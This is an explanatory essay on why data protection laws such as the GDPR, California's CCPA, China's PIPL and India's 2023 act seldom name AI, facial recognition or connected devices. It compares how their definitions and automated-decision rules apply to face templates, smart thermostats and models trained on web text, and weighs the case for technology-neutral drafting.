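# Why comprehensive data protection laws have been slow to address AI and connected devices

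## What data protection law is and how AI and connected devices use personal data

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. A comprehensive data protection law covers such information across most of the economy, including in shops, hospitals and ministries, while narrower laws cover one industry, such as credit reporting, or one technology. The best-known comprehensive law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It covers "personal data", meaning any information relating to a person who has been or could be identified. Most comprehensive laws elsewhere have a similar scope. They seldom name artificial intelligence (AI), facial recognition or connected devices, the physical products with sensors and a network connection that together make up the Internet of Things.

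Laws meant to cover all personal data contain little about AI and connected devices, which now collect and use so much of it. The explanation starts with the technology the drafters knew, which for much of the laws' history was a computer file with an entry for each person.

### From the computer file to the GDPR

The line of data protection law starts with concerns about government and business computers, which a US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare committee set out in 1973 in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. After hearing more than 100 witnesses, the committee concluded that computers were making it far easier for a record system to affect a person's life than for the person to affect the record. It proposed a federal Code of Fair Information Practice based on five principles. No organisation may keep a secret system of records on people. People must be able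 to find out what a record about them contains and how the organisation uses it, to correct it, and to stop the organisation from using information obtained for one purpose for another without their consent. Organisations must also make sure their records are reliable enough for their intended use, and guard against misuse.

King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, trace most modern privacy legislation to this list. They also say it assumes that the state has a legitimate need to collect data about its citizens. The rules therefore focus much more on how fairly an organisation keeps its records than on whether it should have them at all. Later drafters kept this assumption when they applied the principles to private companies.

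Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in the same year, 1973, according to the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf in *172 countries with data privacy laws*. By 1980 more than a third of the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had such laws. Because these laws differed, the OECD adopted guidelines on 23 September 1980. Their aim, according to the 1980 explanatory memorandum, which the OECD (2013) reprinted with its revised guidelines, was to harmonise national rules so that protecting privacy would not hinder the flow of data between countries. The guidelines expanded the American list to eight principles. Organisations should limit what they collect, keep it relevant and accurate, state their purposes by the time they collect it, and stick to those purposes unless the person consents or the law allows otherwise. They should also keep the data secure, be open about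 their practices, let people see and challenge their own data, and be accountable for following the rules.

The expert group debated limiting the guidelines to computers but decided against it. It could not clearly separate automatic from manual handling, and a rule for computers alone would have let record-keepers escape it by going back to other methods. Lawyers now call a statute written this way technology-neutral, meaning that it regulates conduct or effects in general terms without naming particular technologies. The 1980 guidelines were still about organised collections of data, however. The memorandum excluded candid photography unless it had some link to the handling of personal data, for example because someone filed the photograph.

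The OECD guidelines were not binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wanted a treaty, and opened Convention 108 for signature on 28 January 1981. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) records the fear that companies would move their files to "data havens" with weak data laws or none. Some countries had responded by restricting data exports, which threatened the free flow of information. The treaty's common core of binding principles was meant to address both problems. It entered into force on 1 October 1985, according to the Council of Europe's chronology. Its drafters defined "automatic data processing" loosely because they knew the technology was changing. They defined an "identifiable" person more narrowly, as someone who could be easily identified, which excluded identification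 by very sophisticated methods.

That limit was gone by the time of the European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), under which a person is identifiable if anyone could single them out by means reasonably likely to be used. The directive built on Convention 108, but its motive was commercial, because differing national laws could block data at the border between two member states and so obstruct the single market. CORDIS, the EU's information service, gave the example of banks and insurers in *Council adopts Directive on protection of personal data*, saying that separate rules in every country would have made it virtually impossible for them to sell their services across borders. The legislators also included sound and image data in the preamble because the techniques for capturing them were developing quickly.

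An EU directive leaves each member state to write its own law, and those laws diverged. That was the main reason for replacing the directive with the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state. In the GDPR's preamble, the EU described the directive's principles as sound and attributed the problems to fragmented implementation and legal uncertainty. The EU also kept the rules technologically neutral for the same reason as the OECD's experts, that protection tied to particular techniques would invite circumvention.

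Other countries then copied the GDPR, partly because they shared Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing with Europe, according to the think tank CEPA. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds a strong GDPR influence in the first comprehensive laws of Brazil, Thailand, China, Saudi Arabia and India. In MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*, Greenleaf calls the GDPR the most important single influence on new and revised laws but adds that countries vary a great deal in which parts they borrow. By March 2025 he had counted 172 countries with data privacy laws. Few countries are left without one, so he judges in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions of existing laws now matter more than first-time laws.

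### How such a law works: a shop's customer file

Suppose a bicycle shop keeps a file of its customers' names, addresses, emails and purchases. All of this is personal data. If the shop replaces the names with customer numbers but keeps a list matching numbers to names, the file is still personal data, because the shop can use the list to identify the customers. The file becomes anonymous, and the law stops applying to it, only when nobody has a reasonably likely way to work out who the customers are.

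The shop is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. If it pays a cloud company to store a backup, that company is a processor, which handles the data on the shop's behalf. The handbook chapter *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025) uses much the same example to distinguish the two roles. The shop remains the controller even though the cloud company picks the hardware and the security settings. The controller decides which data to hold, how long to keep them and who may receive them, and a cloud company that started making those decisions would become a controller itself. The distinction matters because the controller has most of the duties.

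Before it uses any of the data, the shop needs a legal basis, one of six grounds without which the GDPR forbids the use. Delivering a bicycle to an address is necessary for a contract. Keeping invoices for the tax office is a legal obligation. For a newsletter the shop might ask for consent. For checking orders against past fraud it might rely on legitimate interests, a ground that needs no consent but requires a genuine interest, a real need for the data, and a balancing against the customer's rights. (The remaining two grounds, protecting someone's life and performing a public task, seldom concern a bicycle shop.)

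Two principles then limit what the shop can do. Purpose limitation requires it to specify its purposes when it collects the data and bars it from later using the data in a way incompatible with them, so it cannot collect addresses for delivery and then sell them to an insurer. Data minimisation allows it to hold only the data its purpose requires, so for delivery it may hold an address but not a date of birth.

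Some personal data gets extra protection. If an assistant notes that a customer has a bad knee and needs a certain frame, the note is health data, a type of special category data. The European Union prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

The customer has rights against the shop. King and Meinhardt summarise these as the rights to be told when an organisation collects personal data, to access, correct or delete the data, to have it transferred to another organisation, and to object to its use. If the shop ignores a request, the customer can complain to the data protection authority, an independent public body that can investigate and impose fines. The EU's authorities agree on common guidance in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The law does not cover the customer's own address book, because the household exemption excludes a private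 person's purely personal or household use of data.

All of this works smoothly for the bicycle shop because customers know they handed over their data, the shop knows who is in the file and why, and each person has an entry that someone can find, read out, correct or delete.

### Where faces, devices and web text depart from the file

The shop might also hang a camera over its door to spot known shoplifters. Software finds the face in the camera's image and shifts and scales it to a standard position. A neural network, a program trained on examples, then converts the face into a list of numbers, often 128 or 512 of them, called a biometric template. Its training makes it produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and less similar ones for pictures of different people. The software compares the new template with each one on the shop's watch list and scores their similarity.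 If a score passes a threshold that the operator or vendor has chosen, the system reports a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed shoplifters. Unlocking a phone with a face uses the same steps, but compares the new template with a single stored one.

Unlike a customer file, a shop's facial recognition system collects data that nobody hands over, and visitors may not notice the camera. To find one person on a watchlist, the system has to compute a template for every face it detects, including the faces of people the shop has no interest in. It then holds measurements of their bodies, and a face is harder to change than an email address. A recorded image and the template computed from it can also fall under different rules. European Union law defines biometric data by the technical processing that allows or confirms unique identification, and treats it as special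 category data when the purpose is to identify someone.

A connected thermostat with a motion sensor periodically measures the temperature and detects whether anything has moved in the room. It adds the time and its device number to the readings and sends them over the home network to the maker's server. The maker links the device number to the account the owner opened at installation, which includes a name, an email and perhaps an address. The server works out a heating schedule and sends commands back to the thermostat. The maker may also keep the readings to improve its products or, depending on its terms, pass some of them to third parties.

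A few weeks of room readings from a smart thermostat, linked to an account, show when a household sleeps, goes to work and is away on holiday, without anyone entering that information. The device collects data continuously, whereas a shop collects it at the till. It also collects data about guests, children and cleaners, who neither opened an account nor agreed to the collection. Responsibility for the data is harder to assign too, because the owner bought and installed the device but the maker designed what it sends. A private owner's own use may fall under the household exemption, which does not extend to companies that provide the means for that use.

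The path from web text to a generative AI model is the longest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which the board released in draft for consultation in July 2026, divides the collection into four steps. First, the developer or a contractor chooses sources and criteria. A program then copies material from those sources into storage, sometimes following every link it finds. Other software removes duplicates, page code and unneeded data. Finally, the developer filters out low-quality text and stores the rest in a usable format. The collected material can include names, opinions, quarrels and medical histories.

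The next step is training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model begins as a very large set of more or less random numbers, called weights, which it uses to compute a probability for every token that might come next in a stretch of text. The training program then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1 and rises steeply as the probability nears zero. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process across the whole collection. After training, the developer can distribute the weights without the text.

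Training an AI model has little in common with keeping a customer file. The developer has no direct relationship with the people in the text and, as the EDPB observes, may find it hard to establish whose data it holds. Telling each of them is often impracticable; the board's example is a collection of social media pages and forum posts going back 20 years. People wrote those posts for their own purposes, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not yet have decided on a precise use. The sharpest difference is in deletion. A shop can delete a customer's row, but a trained model has no row for each person, and the board's assessment is that developers cannot easily remove personal data from it with current techniques. Even so, models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them, and *AI Meets the GDPR* describes attacks in which an outsider probes a model to learn whether a person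 was in the training data, or to infer more about someone who was. Whether a model's weights are themselves personal data is in dispute.

Lawyers, regulators and scholars hold four main views on why few rules expressly address these technologies, or on what to do about it, and one person can hold several of them without contradiction. The first is that legislators deliberately chose general wording, which is sufficient because it covers new technologies without amendment. The second is that the laws rest on assumptions about records, purposes and individual control that don't hold for AI. The third is that lawmaking and enforcement are too slow for the technology, however the laws are worded. The fourth is that the law should name AI expressly and include rules written for it.

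## What the statutes say about faces, devices and AI

All four views assume that data protection laws seldom name these technologies. Seven laws make a reasonable sample for checking this. Six are older than ChatGPT: Canada's Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) of 2000, the GDPR of 2016, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD), both of 2018, and the 2021 laws of Virginia and China. India's parliament passed the seventh in August 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT appeared, so legislators had at least some chance to respond to it.

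The table uses each law's wording as first enacted. "Named" means the text mentions the technology or the thing it works on, such as a face. "General" means a broad definition plainly covers ordinary uses. "Arguable" means coverage depends on a disputed legal point. The last column covers software that assesses people or makes decisions about them. Generative models raise separate questions, discussed below.

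| Law as first enacted | Faces | Connected devices | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, PIPEDA (2000) | General: "personal information", s. 2(1) | General: s. 2(1) | General: s. 2(1) |
| EU, GDPR (2016) | Named: "facial images", Art. 4(14) | General: "online identifier", Art. 4(1); radio tags in Recital 30 | General: profiling and automated decisions, Arts 4(4) and 22 |
| California, CCPA (2018) | Named: "face" and "faceprint", § 1798.140(b) | Named: "device", § 1798.140(j) | General: inferences about a consumer, § 1798.140(o) |
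| Brazil, LGPD (2018) | General: biometric data, Art. 5(II) | General: "personal data", Art. 5(I) | General: automated decisions, Art. 20 |
| Virginia (2021) | General as personal data, arguable as biometric data: § 59.1-571 | General: "personal data", § 59.1-571 | General: profiling, §§ 59.1-571 and 59.1-573 |
| China (2021) | Named: "facial recognition", Art. 62(2); biometrics, Art. 28 | General: Art. 4; cameras and identification equipment in public places, Art. 26 | Named: "artificial intelligence", Art. 62(2); automated decisions, Arts 24, 55 and 73 |
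| India (2023) | General: "personal data", s. 2(t) | General: s. 2(t) | General: "automated", s. 2(b) and (x) |

Statutes in the EU, California and China all mention faces, so it is wrong to say that these laws have been slow to address them. That claim is much closer to the truth for AI, a term that only China's law contains. None of these provisions uses the term "Internet of Things", although California defines the devices that make it up.

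A statute may also cover a technology that it doesn't name. Canada's act, the oldest and most general of the seven, is an example. Its long title, which Clym's *The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA)* (2000) reproduces, gives its aim as promoting electronic commerce by protecting personal information. Its main principles come from a model code that a Canadian standards body published in 1996. Yet the act defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual, which certainly includes a biometric template stored next to a customer's name, thermostat readings in a named person's account, and a credit score that a machine computed. The act doesn't, however, contain rules made for these cases, such as a right to have a person review an automated decision.

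### Faces

Most of the legislatures dealt with faces through the term "biometric data", but they defined it so differently that the same picture can count as biometric data under one statute but not another.

Article 4(14) of the GDPR lists facial images as an example of biometric data, but a picture of a face doesn't qualify automatically. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on the ethics and law of information technology, splits the definition into four tests, and the one that requires specific technical processing keeps ordinary photographs out. Recital 51, whose wording appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 51 UK GDPR*, confirms that photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by a technical means that allows unique identification. (A recital is a numbered paragraph of the preamble. It guides interpretation but imposes no duties of its own.)

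The prohibition on processing special category data covers biometric data only if the purpose is to identify someone, according to Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary. The bicycle shop's recording of a visitor is personal data, and the template its software computes from the recording is biometric data. To compare that template with its watch list, the shop needs an exception from the prohibition. Software that only guesses a visitor's age or mood is harder to classify, because it measures the face but may not identify anyone.

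California's definition applies earlier in that sequence. It covers physiological, biological or behavioural characteristics that *can be* used to establish identity. Its examples include imagery of the face from which a template such as a "faceprint" can be extracted, whether or not the business has extracted one. Nearly every sharp photograph of a face would meet that description today, so this is the broadest of the definitions on paper.

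The original California act named the face more explicitly than EU law did but protected it less. It treated biometric information as one more type of personal information and had no stricter category for sensitive data. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018) required a business to tell consumers which categories of information it collected and why. Consumers could ask to see or delete their information and could forbid its sale. A shop in California could therefore run its camera without asking anybody's permission, provided that it gave notice, whereas a shop in the EU needed an exception to a prohibition.

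Virginia's definition of biometric data seems to contradict itself. As reproduced in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act*, it covers data from automatic measurements of biological characteristics that a company uses to identify a specific individual, such as fingerprints, voiceprints, retinas and irises. It then excludes photographs, video and audio recordings, "or data generated therefrom". A face template is usually generated from a photograph or a video frame, so a literal reading excludes most facial recognition from Virginia's biometric rules. But a voiceprint is generated from an audio recording, so the literal reading would also exclude one of the statute's own examples, which is a good reason to doubt it. A narrower reading would exclude the recordings and any by-products that don't identify anyone, but still cover templates.

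The choice matters because a company in Virginia needs a consumer's consent to process sensitive data, which includes biometric data used for identification. If the exclusion covers face templates, the company can create them without consent, and consumers have only the rights that apply to all personal data, such as access and deletion. The exclusion was not accidental. Inside Privacy's *Virginia Legislature Passes Comprehensive Privacy Law* traces similar wording to Washington State's separate biometric privacy law. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act* reports that many of the states that legislated later followed Virginia's more limited model rather than California's.

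Brazil avoided these puzzles by leaving "biometric" undefined. Article 5(II) of *Lei 13.709* (2018) lists genetic or biometric data as sensitive when linked to a natural person, but the law has neither the EU's test of technical processing nor Virginia's exclusion. A face template linked to a name clearly qualifies, but the law leaves regulators and courts to decide whether a plain photograph can.

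China's legislators planned to regulate facial data before the law was final. In December 2020, the journalist Sarah Zheng reported that Yue Zhongming, a spokesman for the legislature's legal affairs commission, had said the law would restrict sensitive information such as facial biometrics to specific purposes and cases of sufficient need. Article 28 of the final law uses the general word "biometrics" and does not mention faces, but this does not mean the drafters overlooked them. Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive information, meaning consent that is not bundled with any other.

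Article 26 of the same law is the closest any of the seven comes to a rule for shop security cameras. The official English version, the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), allows image collection and personal identification equipment in public places only where public security requires it. The operator must put up prominent notices and may use the images and identification data only for public security, unless the individuals separately consent to another use. A shop that wanted to use its security footage to recognise good customers would need each customer's separate consent. The article is hardly technology-neutral, since it applies to a type of equipment in a type of place, but it does not contain the words "face" or "AI".

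India's act has no biometric category. A face template is personal data under section 2(t), which covers any data about an individual who is identifiable by or in relation to it, and it gets the same basic protection as an email address. The government can impose further duties on an organisation by designating it "significant", based partly on how sensitive its data are. Officials decide what counts as sensitive, and the act does not require them to include face data.

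### Connected devices

The GDPR deals with devices through the traces they leave. Recital 30, which the UK kept in its own *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), says that people's devices, applications and tools provide online identifiers, such as internet addresses, cookies and radio frequency identification (RFID) tags. (An RFID tag is a small chip, common in access cards, that returns a number when a scanner queries it.) Combined with other information that a server receives, these identifiers can be used to profile and identify a person. That describes the thermostat fairly well, because its maker can link the device number to a named account.

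Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, anyone assessing whether a person is identifiable should consider the cost and time identification would take, the technology available at the time of processing, and technological developments. Article 5(III) of Brazil's law similarly treats data as anonymous if nobody could identify the person with reasonable technical means available at the time of processing. Under either law, sensor readings too coarse to identify anyone this year could become personal data once better software can pick out individuals, even if the statute doesn't change.

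California went further than the others by defining a device, in section 1798.140(j), as any physical object that can connect to the internet or to another device. This includes connected thermostats, doorbells and cars. But the definition creates no duties for device makers. It only supports other definitions, for example by making clear that data linked to a consumer's device can be linked to the consumer.

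For a smart home, the word "household" in California's act probably matters more. The act's definition of personal information includes information about a household. A 2019 amending bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB874*, also covers households, and counts group data as aggregate only if nobody can reasonably link them to any consumer or household, "including via a device". Four people may share one thermostat, and its maker may never learn which of them walked past the sensor. Under the GDPR, the maker could try to argue that a reading relates to no identifiable person. That argument fails under California's wording because the reading plainly relates to the household.

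In the findings of its 2018 act, the California legislature declared that businesses may know how fast a consumer drives, a consumer's sleep habits and a consumer's precise location, all of which cars, wristbands and phones record. It also acknowledged that California law had "not kept pace" with the growth in the sharing of personal information, a gap the act was meant to close. The findings mention three of the narrower privacy laws the legislature had already passed.

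Virginia's act mentions one connected device, the smart electricity meter. The act treats precise geolocation data as sensitive and requires consent to process it, but excludes data from advanced utility metering systems from this category. Meter data can still be ordinary personal data.

In China, Article 28 counts a person's whereabouts as sensitive, along with all personal information about children under 14. A maker of children's location-tracking watches therefore needs a parent's consent and, under Article 55, an impact assessment before it starts. India's Section 9(3), which is clearly relevant to toys and watches, bars organisations from tracking children or monitoring their behaviour, and defines a child as anyone under 18. The Indian act's illustrations are about phones and apps. In one, a telemedicine app asks for a patient's phone contacts, and her consent doesn't cover them because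 the service doesn't need them. The same reasoning would apply to a television that asked for a contact list, even though the act doesn't mention televisions.

China and India have household exemptions like the EU's, so in all three places the owner of a doorbell camera may have no data protection duties to the neighbours. The maker is still covered by the law, even though it didn't choose where to point the camera. The statutes determine who is responsible for a device's data using only their ordinary test of who the controller is.

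### Automated decisions

None of the other six laws mentions AI, but four of the seven contain rules for decisions that computers make about people. Such rules are older than the current technology. Article 22 of the GDPR, which grew out of Article 15 of the 1995 directive, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

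Brazil's version, Article 20, lets people ask for a review of automated decisions after they are made. The Brazilian news site J1 Diário lists credit, admission to a phone plan, recruitment and the choice of content on social networks among the examples, and notes that the controller must disclose the criteria and procedures. The August 2018 text required a human to carry out the review. Brazil removed that requirement within a year, before the law took effect, so the legislature had considered the issue and changed its mind.

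Virginia lets consumers opt out of profiling used for decisions on matters such as loans, housing, insurance, jobs and health care. A company may profile anyone who does not opt out. The original California act had no equivalent, but it counted inferences drawn from a consumer's data as personal information, so consumers could ask to see a business's conclusions about them as well as the data behind those conclusions.

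Article 24 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021) is the most detailed of these rules. Organisations that use automated decision-making must guarantee transparency and fair results, and they may not give people unreasonably different prices or other terms of trade. When they send people automated recommendations or advertising, they must also offer either an option that ignores the recipient's personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. If a decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Article 55 requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment beforehand, and Article 56 requires them to keep the report for at least three years.

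China's law is the exception to the general pattern because it mentions artificial intelligence, in Article 62(2), but that provision binds no company. It instructs the national internet regulator to coordinate the writing of special rules and standards for small organisations, for sensitive information, and for new technologies and applications such as facial recognition and AI. The law took effect in November 2021. The country's rules on facial recognition, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated, cite the law as one of their legal foundations and took effect in June 2025, more than three and a half years later. They do not apply to the use of facial recognition for research and development or for training algorithms.

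Naming a technology in the main statute didn't quickly produce rules for it, but it did establish who was responsible for writing them. The other six laws didn't assign that responsibility for AI.

India's parliament had the latest example to draw on but made little use of it. The words "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "biometric" and "device" do not appear in India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), the government's online edition. The word "automated" does appear, and section 2(b) defines it as any digital process capable of operating automatically "in response to instructions given or otherwise", which is broad enough to cover any AI system. But the act gives people no right to refuse an automated decision or have one reviewed. The closest provision is section 8(3), which requires an organisation to make sure that personal data are complete, accurate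 and consistent if it is likely to use them for a decision that affects the person. This helps a loan applicant rejected because of a wrong address, but not one rejected because the lender used a bad model with correct data.

India's act is the best evidence in the sample that age alone doesn't explain why laws lack AI provisions. It dates from August 2023, when drafters could have foreseen the technology, yet it looks much like the other laws. One case isn't enough to establish the reason. The bill may have been too far advanced to reopen, or its drafters may have thought general terms were sufficient. Most of the act's duties are not yet in force. The government brought the first sections into effect on 13 November 2025 and set the main obligations to start 18 months later, in May 2027.

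### Web text and trained models

The rules on automated decisions are a poor fit for generative AI because they depend on how a model is used. Article 73 of China's law defines automated decision-making as using computer programs to analyse or assess a person's behaviour, interests, finances, health and the like, and to make decisions. That definition covers an employer using a chatbot to rank job applicants, but not someone using the same chatbot to draft a letter.

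Developers of such models come under these laws earlier, when they collect text about people. The statutes in the sample differ more on this collection than on any other subject. India's act does not apply to personal data that the person has made public. The act gives the example of someone who blogs her views and puts her personal data on social media. A developer could copy her posts for training without getting her consent or telling her. The exclusion depends on who published the data, so the act still applies to a story that a friend posts about her. A program that copies a forum has no obvious way to tell the two kinds of post apart.

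China allows organisations to use information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person clearly refuses. Organisations need consent if the use has a major influence on the person's rights and interests. Canada permits the use of public information without consent only for the types listed in its regulations. The original California act exempted information from government records but expressly excluded biometric information collected without the consumer's knowledge from that exemption. The GDPR has no general exemption for published data, so a developer in the EU needs a legal basis for each person's data in its collection. None of these rules mentions AI, but they probably matter more to a developer than the mention of AI in China's Article 62.

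Two of the laws contain research exceptions that a developer might also invoke. Virginia's act does not restrict a company's internal research to develop, improve or repair products, services or technology, which could include training a model on customer data. India exempts processing necessary for research or statistics if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a specific person and the work follows government standards. It is arguable whether commercial training counts as research under either law.

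The provisions on deletion are the hardest to apply to AI. California's law originally let people ask a business to delete information that it had collected *from* them, which does not clearly describe text that a program took from somebody else's website. India's right to erasure covers only data that a person provided voluntarily or consented to having processed. Where data are technically hard to delete, Article 47 of China's law requires the organisation to stop all processing except storage and security measures. This clause may have been meant for backup tapes. If a model's weights contain personal data, however, the clause read literally would require the developer to stop running the model, because running it is neither storage nor security. None of the seven texts settles whether weights do contain personal data.

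### Police and crime prevention

Police account for much of the best-known use of facial recognition, and several legislatures deliberately limited how far their laws apply to policing. Recital 19 of the GDPR assigns policing to a separate EU directive. Brazil's law excludes public security and criminal investigation. The California and Virginia acts apply to businesses, and Canada's applies mainly to commercial activity. China's law, by contrast, covers state bodies. They must stay within their statutory powers but need not notify people where notice would impede their work.

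India's exemption is unusually wide. Section 17(1)(c) lifts most duties, including notice and consent, where an organisation processes personal data in the interest of preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting any offence. The exemption is not limited to the police, so a shop with a watch list of suspected shoplifters could claim that it is preventing an offence. If a tribunal agreed, the shop would have few duties left beyond keeping the face templates secure. The exemption would still apply even if the act's definitions mentioned facial recognition.

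## The view that general wording is deliberate and sufficient

According to the first of the four views, these statutes barely mention AI because their drafters chose general wording. The EU recorded that choice in Recital 15 of the GDPR, which calls for "technologically neutral" protection to prevent circumvention. *AI Meets the GDPR* describes the regulation's provisions as deliberately open-ended, a trade-off the EU had to make for the law to outlast the technology of its day.

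The EU's general wording was clearly deliberate. Whether it is sufficient is harder to judge and depends on what legislators gain by not naming specific technologies.

### Why drafters avoid naming technologies

A statute can long outlast a technology it names. *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* (Birnhack, 2012) describes the US Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which regulates any "video tape service provider". The act still applied after video tapes fell out of use because Congress had defined the provider's goods as cassettes "or similar audio visual material". In 2012 a federal district court relied on that phrase to apply the act to the streaming service Hulu. By contrast, American surveillance law has separate rules for separate means of communication, and before Congress updated it in 1986, courts struggled to decide which rules applied to cordless phones.

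Naming a technology in a law also encourages evasion. If a law regulates operators of a particular kind of machine, engineers have a reason to build one that does the same job but falls outside the definition. A statute on cameras that recognise faces, for example, would not cover a camera that recognises people by their walk, while a rule about data that identify a person would cover both. Virginia's exclusion of data generated from photographs and recordings shows how much trouble describing formats can cause even when nobody is trying to evade the law.

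The third argument is that general wording protects competition. If a legislature accepts only one method of signing documents electronically, developers have less reason to invent a better one, and users may stay with the approved method because switching is expensive. Several US states passed electronic signature laws of this kind, and a federal statute overrode them in 2000. This argument matters less for data protection. Birnhack found that European discussion of the 1995 directive's neutrality was about flexibility and harmonising national laws, and that innovation played no part in it.

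These arguments don't all support the same kind of law. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, separates four aims legislators may have when they regulate information and communications technology. They may want a particular result, however people achieve it. They may want equivalent activities to have equivalent rules, for example online and on paper. They may want to avoid discriminating between technologies that have the same effects, or to leave room for technologies that don't exist yet. Recital 15 is mostly about equal treatment, and also applies the GDPR to paper filing systems as well as computers. The defence of general wording for AI depends on leaving room for future technologies, the only one of these aims that drafters can't check when they write the law.

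Koops concludes that legislation should avoid referring to specific technologies only to the extent that it lasts reasonably well and still gives people enough legal certainty. The right balance depends on the purpose of the law, how quickly the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room the wording leaves for interpretation. Koops suggests putting more specific rules beneath a general statute, or mixing abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically. China's law roughly follows the first approach by requiring the internet regulator to write special rules for facial recognition and AI.

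General wording also helps regulators. In *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, Maxwell and Bourreau (2015) give the example of the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission can apply to a new product without worrying about overstepping its jurisdiction. They also warn that this freedom may tempt regulators to intervene in new markets too early, and that companies may put off investing in a technology if they are unsure whether a rule covers it.

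### The European Parliament study of 2020

Sartor (2020) tested this view by examining whether AI could comply with the GDPR's principles. The study, *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, was written with Francesca Lagioia for the European Parliament's science and technology panel. Many of the GDPR's provisions affect AI, although none mentions it explicitly, and the study acknowledges that some conflict with the way AI developers work. Machine learning benefits from vast amounts of data, which companies often use for purposes they had not fully settled when they collected it. These practices are in tension with the principles of data minimisation and purpose limitation.

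Sartor and Lagioia resolve the conflict by interpretation. Purpose limitation forbids only incompatible reuse, so a flexible reading of compatibility can allow a model to be trained on data collected earlier for another purpose. Under the GDPR, reuse for statistics is already presumed compatible. Minimisation can sometimes mean making data harder to link to individuals, for instance by replacing names with codes, instead of holding less data. A company can meet its duty to inform people by explaining an AI system's purpose and limits without unnecessary technical detail.

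The study also distinguishes two easily confused uses of a person's record. A developer may include the record in a training set to learn general correlations, or a company may apply the finished model to that person to predict, for example, whether they will repay a loan. Sartor and Lagioia want the law to allow training broadly, with precautions against abuse, but to treat the prediction as new personal data, subject to all the usual rules.

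On this basis they concluded that the GDPR "does not require major changes in order to address AI applications", and that authorities and courts could interpret it without substantially hindering AI or putting European companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

The same study finds that the GDPR "abounds in vague clauses and open standards", which often require someone to balance competing interests. AI makes this balancing harder because it is new and complex and its effects are so broad. The questions the study leaves open include how far a company must explain an individual decision, whether automated decisions must meet a standard of reasonableness, and which AI applications are risky enough to need an assessment in advance.

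Sartor and Lagioia see some merit in open standards, which leave room to experiment and avoid the tendency of strict rules to cover too much or too little. But controllers have to find an acceptable solution themselves, which may be difficult and expensive. The GDPR's heavy fines make this worse, and a small company that can't tell what compliance requires may drop the project. Maxwell and Bourreau describe the same problem with any rule that prescribes a result and leaves the means open. Everyone understands a requirement to install a certain component, but a small firm told only what to achieve may not know which technology would be good enough. They suggest that the rule give examples of acceptable technologies without excluding others.

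The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Suppose the bicycle shop wants to train a model on five years of purchases to predict which customers will need a repair. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, the shop must consider, among other things, how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, the possible consequences for customers, and any safeguards. Because this provision already exists, Parliament has no gap to fill and the law needs no major change. But the shop can consider every factor honestly and still not know whether it may train the model, since authorities might disagree about whether predicting repairs is a natural extension of selling bicycles. The finding that the law is adequate therefore means that authorities can read the GDPR in a way that suits AI, but somebody still has to choose that reading and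 tell the shop about it.

Sartor and Lagioia accordingly address most of their recommendations to data protection authorities, above all the EDPB, which they want to issue specific guidance on the many questions the text doesn't answer. Some of their proposals go beyond guidance, because an authority can't create a new duty by publishing an opinion. They suggest that it may be useful to make companies notify authorities of systems that profile individuals and make decisions about them, and they favour a duty to give individual explanations where feasible and reasonable. "No major changes" therefore slightly understates what the study proposes. The study also dates from June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and dealt mainly with systems that make predictions about people, so it is much weaker evidence about models that generate text.

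Regulators have since publicly adopted the study's more reassuring finding. In January 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a legal advisory on how the state's existing consumer protection, civil rights, competition and privacy laws apply to AI. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 likewise treat web scraping for generative AI as an activity the GDPR already governs. These statements rebut the defence that a law can't apply to a product invented after it was passed. They are weaker evidence that general wording is enough, because Bonta's advisory also described new California laws written specifically for AI.

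### An older picture of computing

Birnhack objects that a law can avoid naming any technology and still depend on one. He noticed that the fifteen examples in the 1995 directive's definition of "processing", from collection to destruction, are in chronological order. They follow data that are expected to go into a database. Someone collects the data, organises and stores them, uses them, passes them to others and finally deletes them. The person the data describe takes part only at the start, when the collector can explain the purpose and the person can refuse. Most of the directive's other rights and duties are meant to extend that person's influence to the later stages.

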